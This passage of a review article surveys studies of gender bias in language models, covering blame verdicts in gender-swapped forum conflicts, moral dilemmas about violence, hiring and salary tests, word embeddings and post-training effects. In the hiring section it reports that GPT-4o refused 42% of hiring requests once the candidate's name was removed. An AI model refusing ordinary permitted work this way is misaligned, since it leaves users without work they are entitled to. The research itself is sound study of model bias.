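Each odds ratio applies to a single post, so its effect depends on that post's initial chance of blame. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 10% chance to about 50%. But the regression estimates GPT-5 mini's chance of blaming the narrator of a typical post at about 0.006%, which the same ratio raises only to about 0.05%. Qwen's chance on a typical post rises from about 5% to 13%, so its smaller ratio changes more verdicts. Across all posts with a male narrator, GPT-5 mini blamed him 14% of the time when the other party was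 a man and 23% when it was a woman. That 9-point increase describes what users would see better than the odds ratio does.

"Blame" also includes verdicts that everyone was at fault. In the university example, GPT-5 mini blames the man for putting pressure on his girlfriend but also calls her behaviour childish. A harsher verdict on the narrator therefore doesn't always mean that the model found the woman blameless.

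#### Couples, ratings and countries

Changing one person's gender in a romantic conflict also changes whether the couple is of the same sex, which could affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romantic partners. A female other party still raised the odds of blame in all four models, but by a factor of 2.1 to 4.2, compared with 2.7 to 9.2 in the full analysis, so romantic conflicts explain only part of this effect. The leniency toward female narrators remained significant in three models and narrowly missed significance in Qwen (p = .057).

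The researchers then asked the models to rate the other party from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, using 15% of the posts. When that person was a woman instead of a man, the ratings changed in the same direction in every model:

| Quality of the other party | Change when she is a woman |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | +0.30 to +0.61 |
| Need for protection | +0.31 to +0.52 |
| Sympathy | +0.42 to +0.50 |
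| Reasonableness | +0.29 to +0.49 |
| Harm suffered | +0.29 to +0.47 |
| Agency | −0.22 to −0.15 |
| Responsibility for the conflict | −0.55 to −0.34 |

"Agency" here means control over the situation, not an assertive personality. The changes are small, since half a point is about 5.6 points out of 100. In three of the four models, though, the verdict was more likely to turn against the narrator in posts whose sympathy and reasonableness ratings rose more, and the same was mostly true of harm. DeepSeek showed little of this pattern.

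These ratings are some of the closest evidence so far of a link between how a model describes a woman and how it judges a case. The models gave the ratings and the verdicts in response to separate prompts, so they weren't just staying consistent with something they had just written. But the link does not show that sympathy caused the verdicts. The ratings also concern one person in a detailed story, and a model could find that woman sympathetic without rating women in general any higher.

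To test whether the effect depends on culture, Sharma and colleagues told the models to answer as a person, a man or a woman from each of 19 countries. DeepSeek cleared nearly every narrator and produced too few changes to analyse. In each of the other three models, the odds of blame were higher when the other party was female, in all 57 combinations of country and role. The size of the effect had no clear relation to gender equality in the country, unlike the human ratings of photographs collected by Krys and colleagues. The result is better evidence about the models than about the countries, because a model told to answer as a Norwegian or a Pakistani may be a poor guide to what people there think.

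#### What the forum's readers can't settle

All the conflicts come from one English-language forum, and the researchers chose posts on which readers mostly agreed. In a check of 50 of GPT-4o's rewrites, the narrator had the intended gender in 92% and the other party did in all 50, so the true effect of the narrator's gender may be slightly larger than the measured one.

A more serious gap is the lack of a human comparison. Readers voted only on the original posts, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their verdicts if the genders had been different. Llama may also have been too lenient in some cases when the other party was a man. It changed from clearing to blaming the narrator of some posts when the other party became a woman, and readers had found the original narrator at fault in 44% of those posts, compared with 17% of posts where its verdict never changed.

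### Violence against a woman or a man

The same imbalance is far stronger in an older test of extreme dilemmas. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether it is acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 rated harassing a woman 1 in all 50 runs. Its ratings for harassing a man averaged 3.34, close to the 3.61 for sacrificing a person's life. It rated abusing a woman 1 every time it answered, while its ratings for abusing a man averaged 4.20. The ratings for torture, 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, did not differ significantly.

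A second dilemma gave both people a gender. A bomb disposal expert, Andrew or Amanda, can disarm a bomb only by kidnapping and hurting an innocent bystander, Adam or Anna. The average ratings of whether the violence is acceptable were:

| Expert | Adam is the victim | Anna is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda | 6.40 | 3.10 |

Changing the victim from a man to a woman lowers the rating by 2.1 or 3.3 points, depending on the expert's gender. Changing the expert from a man to a woman raises it by 2.55 or 1.35 points, depending on the victim's gender. As in the Reddit conflicts, the gender of the person affected matters more than the gender of the person whose conduct is being judged.

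Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rank the same acts by how wrong they are. It usually ranked sacrificing a life as the worst, followed by torture, abuse and harassment, and did not distinguish between female and male victims. A test that used only this ranking would have shown no bias.

The dilemmas use very few wordings, so the results may not hold for other wordings. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Dolan (2026), in *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*, quotes Capraro's own warning that the paper doesn't claim today's models behave exactly the same way. When Capraro and Bolzoni later tested newer models, the results varied, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still treated abuse of a woman and abuse of a man very differently.

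Neither test shows that the models judge women's character more favourably than men's. A person can think it worse to hurt a woman because women seem more vulnerable, and seeing women as vulnerable is not especially flattering to them.

### The same answer with a different label

Goldberg's design is easy to copy with a model. In *MALIBU Benchmark*, Mirza, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write answers to tasks such as guiding a client through a fitness programme. They labelled each answer as a woman's or a man's, then had several copies of GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3 discuss and score it from 0 to 10.

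Both models gave answers higher scores for creativity, accuracy, efficiency and reliability when they were labelled as written by a woman. The differences were highly statistically significant, but that doesn't show how large they were. The copies also debated before scoring, which could have strengthened a slight preference. When Mirza and colleagues had the models choose between two nearly identical answers with different labels, gender produced a larger imbalance than race or religion in both models. The gender imbalance was modest in GPT-4o mini, where no group's win rate was more than 6.25% from the average.

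This result differs from the human one, in which men had a very small advantage on average when the work was identical. This result also concerns accuracy and reliability, so a good opinion of women's warmth can't easily explain it.

### Hiring

A job application is a more realistic version of the same experiment, and the evidence is much larger. Four recent studies find that most models slightly favour women:

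- Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models two CVs for the same job, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and then swapped the names. In a separate test, the models rated each CV alone.
- Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 13 models whether to call back each of two matched candidates, using 48,048 pairs per model and real American job postings.
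- Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applicants for a job, a loan and a flat, with gender stated in the prompt.
- Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each with 12 pairs of names.

| Study | Question | Result |
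|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Which of two CVs is better? | Models chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado | How good is this CV, from 1 to 10? | Women slightly higher, by a negligible amount |
| Gao and colleagues | Call this person back, yes or no? | Ten models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points, two showed no gap, and GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 |
| Chupilkin | How strongly do you recommend a final interview, from 0 to 100? | Women 0.37 points higher |
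| Hoffstedde and colleagues | How good is this candidate, from 1 to 10? | Women 0.16 higher, or 1.8 points out of 100 |

The gap is consistent but small when a model considers one applicant at a time. In the study by Gao and colleagues, nine of the 12 models released since 2024 had a gap of less than one percentage point, and the largest gap came from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024. Chupilkin found that women had an advantage of 0.53 points for loans and 0.72 for flats. For loans, flats and jobs, a university degree added more points than being a woman did, even though the prompts held income or work experience constant. His job applicants were so well qualified that their ratings averaged nearly 95, which left little room for a gap.

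Rozado's figure of 56.9% looks larger because it comes from a forced choice, where even a very slight preference can decide the answer.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried to remove the gap. Telling the models in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference overall. Deleting the name removed nearly all of the advantage, which confirms that the models were responding to the name. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests without a name, apparently because of a conflict with its content filter.

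#### Where men come out ahead

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports the clearest contrary result. The researchers gave 332,044 Indian job advertisements to six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked each model to recommend one of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X. The share of recommendations that went to women ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma, and most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Even after the researchers adjusted the cut-offs so that each model chose women half of the time, most models recommended women for lower-paid jobs. The jobs for which Llama 3.1 recommended women paid about 9% less than those for which it recommended men, and for Ministral they paid less than half as much. An older Llama model recommended women for slightly better-paid jobs.

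The models are small and now fairly old, but their age doesn't fully explain the result. Llama 3.1 8B chose women only 41% of the time in this test, yet it called women back slightly more often than men in the test by Gao and colleagues. One difference is that the Indian test gives the model only an advertisement and the two candidates' titles, so stereotypes about jobs have more influence than they would alongside two full résumés. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that Llama was more likely to recommend a woman if the advertisement mentioned empathy, and a man if it mentioned aggression or supervision.

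Pay is the other exception. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but recommended lower pay for the women. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a pay gap in a larger test, in which five models read female and male versions of 2,484 résumés in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average salary estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The same models also wrote short recommendations, which used more adjectives for warmth and fewer for agency for women than for men.

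At first sight, this is the pattern from the start of the section, with warmer words for women and more money for men. But the résumés themselves differed in more than gender. The women's versions contained words such as "empathetic" and "people manager", and the men's contained words such as "decisive" and "technical lead". To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and crossed the names and pronouns with the descriptions, so that some women were "decisive" and some men "empathetic". They tested four models in both roles:

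| What changed | Effect on salary estimate | Effect on adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Name, title and pronouns, from female to male | Higher in 3 of 4 models as recruiter, and in 1 of 4 as expert | Rarely significant |
| Description, from typically female to typically male | Higher in all 8 cases | Accounts for most of the difference |

The models were therefore mostly repeating adjectives they had read, so the study is weak evidence that they themselves attribute more warmth to women. It is better evidence that the wording of a résumé affects the salary a model estimates. Candidates whose résumés used the typically male wording got higher estimates, whether the name was a man's or a woman's. Personality isn't the only possible reason, because some of those phrases also suggest a different job, and a technical lead may earn more than a people manager. Still, if one model writes a warm reference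 for a woman and another uses it to suggest a salary, the warm wording could lower her pay.

### Trait scores and judgements in the same model

None of these studies tests whether a model's positivity gap predicts its judgements. We can only compare results for the same model across studies, and these are inconsistent. GPT-3.5 gave women the highest warmth ratings of any group in Ostrow and Lopez's test, but it was the only model that favoured men in the callback study. GPT-4o mini favoured women when scoring labelled answers and choosing whom to call back, but it estimated higher salaries for men. The comparison is rough, because the studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5 and the warmth question was about society's views. Even so, it suggests that one favourable score or judgement doesn't reliably predict another.

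A direct test would give the same models a balanced trait list and a set of judgements, in separate conversations. It would need many models, because a correlation between trait scores and judgements has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level with ten models, and about 0.36 with 30. Models from one company also tend to resemble each other, so 30 models provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would.

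Comparing jobs within each model would avoid much of this problem. A tester could take Rozado's 70 professions, have a separate panel decide which traits matter for each, and ask every model how likely the average woman and the average man are to have them. If a model's trait beliefs drive its hiring decisions, it should favour women most in the professions where it rates them furthest above men on the relevant traits. The tester could then add the same description to a woman's and a man's CV, as Keita and colleagues did. If the model had been relying on its beliefs about women and men in general, stating each candidate's traits should narrow the gap in its hiring decisions.

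## What could produce the gap and what it means

A model that rates women more favourably than men could be repeating human stereotypes, showing tendencies learned in post-training, or reflecting real average differences between women and men. The gap could also come from the test. Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and several can be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test that would help separate it |
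|---|---|---|
| The model repeats stereotypes in human text | Women lead mainly on communal traits, and already do before post-training | Give the same trait list to the model before and after post-training |
| Post-training discourages unfavourable statements about women more than about men | Men get more bad traits, and this gap appears or grows late | Make the same comparison for bad traits alone |
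| Answers track real average differences | The gap matches measured differences trait by trait, including those unflattering to women | Include traits on which common stereotypes are wrong |
| The gap comes from the list or the prompt | It shrinks or reverses with other traits or wordings | Repeat the test with a balanced list and many wordings |

### Stereotypes in human text

Eagly explains gender stereotypes with *social role theory*, according to which people infer a group's traits from the roles in which they usually see its members. Someone who sees more women than men looking after children concludes that women in general are warm, even though the work calls for warmth from anyone who does it.

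Koenig and Eagly (2014), in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, tested the idea on groups ranging from White women to the rich and high school dropouts. They asked people which jobs each group was especially likely to hold, and the answers generally agreed with US labour statistics. The stereotype of each group closely matched the traits people associated with its typical jobs. When participants in an experiment read that a group's typical roles would change, their predictions of its future traits followed the new roles more than the current stereotype.

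Critics object that women's roles have changed enormously while gender stereotypes have not. Christa Nater, the lead author of the 40-nation polling study, replies that women who reach high positions often do so in organisations with a caring purpose, such as nonprofits and schools. Northwestern University gives a similar explanation for why people credit women with more communion, but not more agency, where women hold more political power. Women in government more often run departments for families and children than for finance or defence. Explanations like these could be used to explain away almost any result. But the theory also predicted that the communal stereotype would be stronger where women are more concentrated in caring jobs. The polls could have contradicted that prediction, but they confirmed it.

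#### Good and bad words

Language models learn from text, so social roles can influence them only through what people write. Researchers often study such writing with *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, computed word embeddings from seven collections of English conversations, books, films and television, totalling more than 65 million words. They measured how much closer words such as "she" and "mother", and words such as "he" and "father", were to good words than to bad ones. Women had more favourable associations than men, by a standardised difference of 0.53. The difference ranged from 0.96 in young children's speech to −0.19 in children's films and television. Results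 were generally similar in a collection of more than 600 billion words from the web, the kind of text language models learn from.

The choice of words limits what this result means. The bad words include "murder", "killer", "torture" and "disease", and the good ones include "fun" and "laughter". Men commit most murders, so words for men will appear near "killer" more often even if no writer describes men in general as cruel.

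Studies of fiction and biography have a similar problem. *The Cinderella Complex* finds happier words around female characters than around male ones in film synopses, film scripts and books, but a happy character isn't necessarily a good one. In *Wikigender* (2022), a program guessed the gender of people in Wikipedia biographies from adjectives alone and was right only 54.6% of the time. The adjectives most typical of men included "offensive" and "defensive", which the study counted as negative, though in an athlete's biography they probably describe a position on the team. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that word lists in general have this weakness because they assume that a word's context stays constant.

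Some of the favourable language about women concerns their looks. "Beautiful" was the adjective most typical of women on Wikipedia, and *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019) finds that the adjectives writers use for women describe bodies and emotions more often than those they use for men.

#### Trait words and other languages

Words for personality traits match a trait test more closely. Charlesworth and colleagues ranked 170 of them from most male to most female. "Gentle", "affectionate" and "pleasant" were near the female end, but so were "worried", "tense" and "careless". "Strong", "frank" and "responsible" were near the male end, along with "cruel", "shallow" and "stupid". The ranking looks more like a split between communal and agentic traits than between good and bad ones. Most of the individual associations were not statistically significant.

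Overall, 76% of the traits were closer to words for women. Bailey and colleagues found that their longer list of traits leaned towards men, so neither result reliably shows how favourably people write about women. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) suggests one possible reason why such results conflict. In a widely used set of embeddings, roughly the 3,000 most common words tend to lean male and rarer words female. Comparing good and bad words that are equally common would remove much of this problem.

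Some results show no advantage for women. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) finds no clear difference between women's and men's names in how positive their associations are. *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders* (Young, 2020) describes a study of 45 languages by David DeFranza and colleagues. In web text, positive words were closer to words for men in 19 of the 28 languages with grammatical gender (which include Spanish and Hindi), but in none of the 17 without it. Grammar may produce some of this difference, because adjectives in many gendered languages have a masculine default form.

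The gap in models has also varied by language. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians* (2021) studied pretrained models in seven languages. Male politicians had more negative associations than female ones in English, but the reverse was true in most of the others.

These differences between languages can help test where a model's gap comes from. If it comes from the training text, it should be smaller in Spanish or Hindi than in English, or even favour men. A gap that comes from post-training would probably carry over from one language to another.

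### Post-training

Fulgu and Capraro make the best-known argument that post-training is responsible for the gap. Besides the dilemmas about violence, they gave GPT models pairs of short phrases written in the style of a schoolchild, most of them stereotypical of girls or boys, and asked for a possible writer's name, age and gender. They scored how often the answers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). GPT-3.5 scored 0.05 for the girls' phrases and 0.54 for the boys', because it often attributed phrases about football or becoming a firefighter to girls. GPT-4o scored 0.03 and 0.25.

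Fulgu and Capraro argue that training text is unlikely to produce this pattern, since models without post-training tend to follow stereotypes. They suggest that the people who rate a model's answers reward it for placing women in traditionally male roles, but not for placing men in traditionally female ones. GPT-4's answers to the dilemmas also support this argument. If it had learned from human writing to be protective of women in general, it should have objected more to torturing a woman than to torturing a man, as it did with abuse. But its ratings of torture did not differ significantly by the victim's gender. Fulgu and Capraro point out that torture is less central than abuse to public debate about gender equality.

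The argument is plausible, but Fulgu and Capraro didn't compare any model before and after post-training. They also cite GPT-3.5's own explanations, which often mentioned diversity, but those are generated text, not a record of how the model was trained. GPT-4 ranked the same acts without regard to gender, which they take as a sign that trainers introduced the bias unintentionally. But post-training could equally have taught GPT-4 to give even-handed answers whenever women and men appear in the same list.

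#### One model at four stages

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) makes the missing comparison, although it measures stories instead of traits. It uses OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developers publish its training data and a saved copy from each stage of training. The first copy, the *base model*, has had no post-training. The second has learned from examples of good replies, the third also from pairs of better and worse replies, and the fourth also from tasks that a computer can check.

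Each copy wrote stories about people in 15 occupations. Some prompts stated the person's gender, and others let the model choose. One program labelled each sentence positive or negative to measure *sentiment*. Another measured *regard*, which is how favourably the text portrays the person. Adding up the study's estimates gives the following gaps, in standard deviations. A gap above zero means women scored higher.

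| Measure | Base model | After example replies | After paired replies | After checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, gender stated | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Regard, gender stated | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.49 | +0.37 |
| Sentiment, gender chosen by model | +0.18 | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| Regard, gender chosen by model | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's regard was already significantly higher for women, which supports the explanation that the gap comes from human text. The sentiment gap was close to zero in the base model and appeared after the first stage of post-training. By the last stage, sentiment had fallen by 1.63 standard deviations for men and 1.23 for women. Stories about men had therefore gained more negative sentences than stories about women, which is roughly what one would expect if post-training discourages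 unfavourable statements about women. But the prompts asked for the challenges that each person faced, and a negative sentence about losing a job is not a criticism of the worker's character.

The timing of the sentiment gap is also hard to interpret, because the prompt changed just as the gap appeared. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the opening of a story to complete and gave the other copies instructions. The three later copies had identical prompts, and the gap did not grow between them.

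When the model chose the character's gender itself, the sentiment gap moved in men's favour. A general tendency to avoid writing negative things about women should have affected those stories too, so the model may have learned to avoid them only when a user mentions a woman. This comparison is less reliable, however, because a model may choose women for some kinds of story and men for others, even within the same occupation.

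Post-training also made the model choose female characters more often, with odds 3.14 times as high after the last stage as in the base model. The base model already chose women at a rate above their share of US workers in nearly all of the 84 occupations examined. This fits Fulgu and Capraro's results with schoolchildren's phrases, but the tendency evidently began before post-training.

The source of the shift toward female characters is still unknown. In the example replies, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the occupations referred to men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither fact can explain the shift. These counts also don't show whether the replies describe women more favourably, which matters more for the sentiment gap.

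A trait test could use the same four copies. It would need one prompt format that works for all of them, such as a question followed by "Answer:", and should report good and bad traits separately. If the base model linked "kind" more to women, but the model linked "selfish" more to men only after post-training, both explanations would be partly right.

### Real average differences

People are often right about which gender scores higher on a given measure. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*, reports on a review by Eagly and Judith Hall of 57 studies covering traits, abilities, attitudes and jobs. In 85% of 673 comparisons, people correctly said whether women or men were higher. Their average estimates correlated with the measured differences at 0.77, and individual people's estimates at 0.54.

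The estimates were less accurate about the size of the differences. People underestimated them in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance, and overestimated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. A trait test is mostly about personality, so a model that repeats people's beliefs would tend to exaggerate real differences.

Some of the studies in the review also judged accuracy against people's descriptions of themselves. Women may rate themselves as kind partly because others expect them to be, so a match with self-reports is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with observed behaviour.

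Real differences between women and men would explain a lead for women on warmth better than they explain the results for bad traits. Women rate themselves as less emotionally stable than men rate themselves, so a model that reflected this difference should call women moodier. The tests with photographs and names found the opposite, although they used older models.

To separate accuracy from stereotype, a tester can use cases like the 15% of comparisons that people got wrong. A model that follows the data should answer these correctly, while one that repeats popular beliefs should make the same mistakes as people. Where popular beliefs match the data, the tester can compare the size of the model's gap with the measured gap.

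#### From an average to a person

Even an accurate average is a poor guide to an individual when the groups overlap. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, a study of language on Facebook, finds that women's and men's use of 1,281 topics differs by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, and by 0.5 or more for only five topics. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring gender outscores one from the other gender about 53% of the time when the difference is 0.12, and only 64% of the time when it is 0.5.

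Knowing something about the person makes the group average less useful. A standard formula for combining the two is

best estimate = r × evidence about the person + (1 − r) × average for the group

where r is the reliability of the evidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose women really are kinder on average by 0.3 standard deviations. If a model knows only a person's gender, r is 0, and it should rate the woman 0.3 higher. If it also has identical references for a woman and a man with a reliability of 0.8, the difference should fall to 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. A model that still rates her 0.3 higher is giving her gender five times the weight it deserves.

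Koenig and Eagly describe two ways people misjudge someone who differs from a stereotype. Even people who are right about how gentle the average man is may see an unusually gentle man as more typical than he is, or may exaggerate his gentleness because it stands out.

### The list and the prompt

An unbalanced trait list or a single unusual wording can also produce a gap. In the OLMo stories, the direction of the sentiment gap depended on whether the prompt stated a gender. A gap that persists when the traits, wording and format change needs another explanation. If two copies of a model give different answers to the same questions, the trait list alone can't explain the difference, although post-training may have changed how the model responds to a particular wording.

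### Benevolence toward women or bias against men

Knowing the cause of the gap would not tell us what a favourable score means. The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske argue that people can view women warmly and still have low regard for their authority. They distinguish *hostile sexism*, resentment of women who seem to be taking power from men, from *benevolent sexism*, a protective affection for women who keep to traditional roles. A benevolent sexist might praise women as gentle and pure and conclude that they need a man to make the hard decisions.

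*Beyond prejudice as simple antipathy*, a study of 15,000 people in 19 nations, found that benevolent sexism predicted assigning positive traits to women and hostile sexism predicted assigning negative ones. Nations that scored high on one tended to score high on the other, and both predicted greater gender inequality. A gap in women's favour is therefore compatible with a belief that women should not be in charge.

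In *Bad but Bold* (2004), Glick and his colleagues found a matching pattern in views of men. The 8,360 participants, from 16 nations, gave men less positive but more powerful traits than women. The researchers argue that even an unflattering picture of men can support inequality if it presents them as made for dominance. For example, people may dislike a man they see as arrogant and ruthless but still think he is naturally suited to be in charge.

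Others read the gap as a bias against men. If a model is more likely to call a man selfish than a woman when it has the same information about both, it treats him worse, whatever the history behind the difference. It doesn't help him that the model also associates men with power, especially if he has none. Fulgu and Capraro come close to this view when they warn that efforts at inclusion can lead to unintended discrimination. A sceptic could add that Glick and Fiske's theory is hard to refute with trait scores, because it counts both favourable and unfavourable views of women as possible signs of sexism.

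The 1991 Purdue study tested for ambivalence toward women and found none, which seems to conflict with Glick and Fiske's account. But its students judged women in general, while hostile sexism is aimed mainly at women who challenge men's power. A person could like women in general and still resent a female boss. A tester can check for this in a model by adding targets such as "a housewife" and "a female executive", each with a male counterpart.

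Separate scores can show which description fits a model better:

- If women lead on communal traits, men lead on agentic ones, and men's extra bad traits mostly concern dominance (such as "arrogant"), the pattern is "bad but bold".
- If men get more bad traits of every kind and have no lead on agency or competence, "bias against men" is the better description.
- If women lead on good traits of every kind, including the agentic ones, benevolent sexism becomes a less likely explanation.

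The photograph tests fall between the first two patterns. The models assigned men "powerful" and "arrogant", but also "lazy", "unreliable" and "dumb", which are negative traits that don't suggest boldness. The tests included too few positive agentic traits to show which pattern fits better.

The list should also cover faults that people attribute to women in private. *Behind Closed Doors* (2026) argues that people stereotype women as uncommunal, and that this helps explain why people distrust successful women and watch them more closely for misconduct. The article opens with an old complaint about women's hypocrisy and false tears. The list would miss this stereotype if its only negative communal traits were forms of excessive kindness, such as "clingy", so it also needs words like "two-faced" and "manipulative".

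Trait scores can't show whether a warm stereotype harms women. The harm depends on how the stereotype affects the model's decisions, for example whether it recommends "supportive" candidates for lower-paid jobs.

### Whether a model can hold an attitude

Psychologists infer a person's attitude from what the person says and does, because they can't observe it directly. A model can have a favourable attitude toward women in the same limited sense, which doesn't require it to feel anything, if it consistently evaluates them favourably across traits, overall ratings and decisions, and if this tendency predicts its answers to new questions.

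There is little evidence so far of such consistency across tasks. GPT-4 judged violence against women and men differently in the dilemmas but equally in the ranking. Fulgu and Capraro treat the ranking as the model's explicit view and the dilemmas as evidence of an implicit one. GPT-4 may instead have learned a separate habit for each kind of question, neither of which was its real view. A third task could help decide between these explanations, because a hidden preference should affect it too.

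A gap in a base model's answers is probably better described as a pattern in what people write than as the model's "attitude", because a base model continues text by many different writers. Charlesworth and colleagues similarly use embeddings to measure *collective representations*, ideas that a society shares and expresses in its language, rather than any individual's thoughts. An assistant answers in a more stable manner because its developers trained it to. But telling a model that it is a woman can still change its answers, so a tester who describes the model's attitude should say which instructions it had been given.
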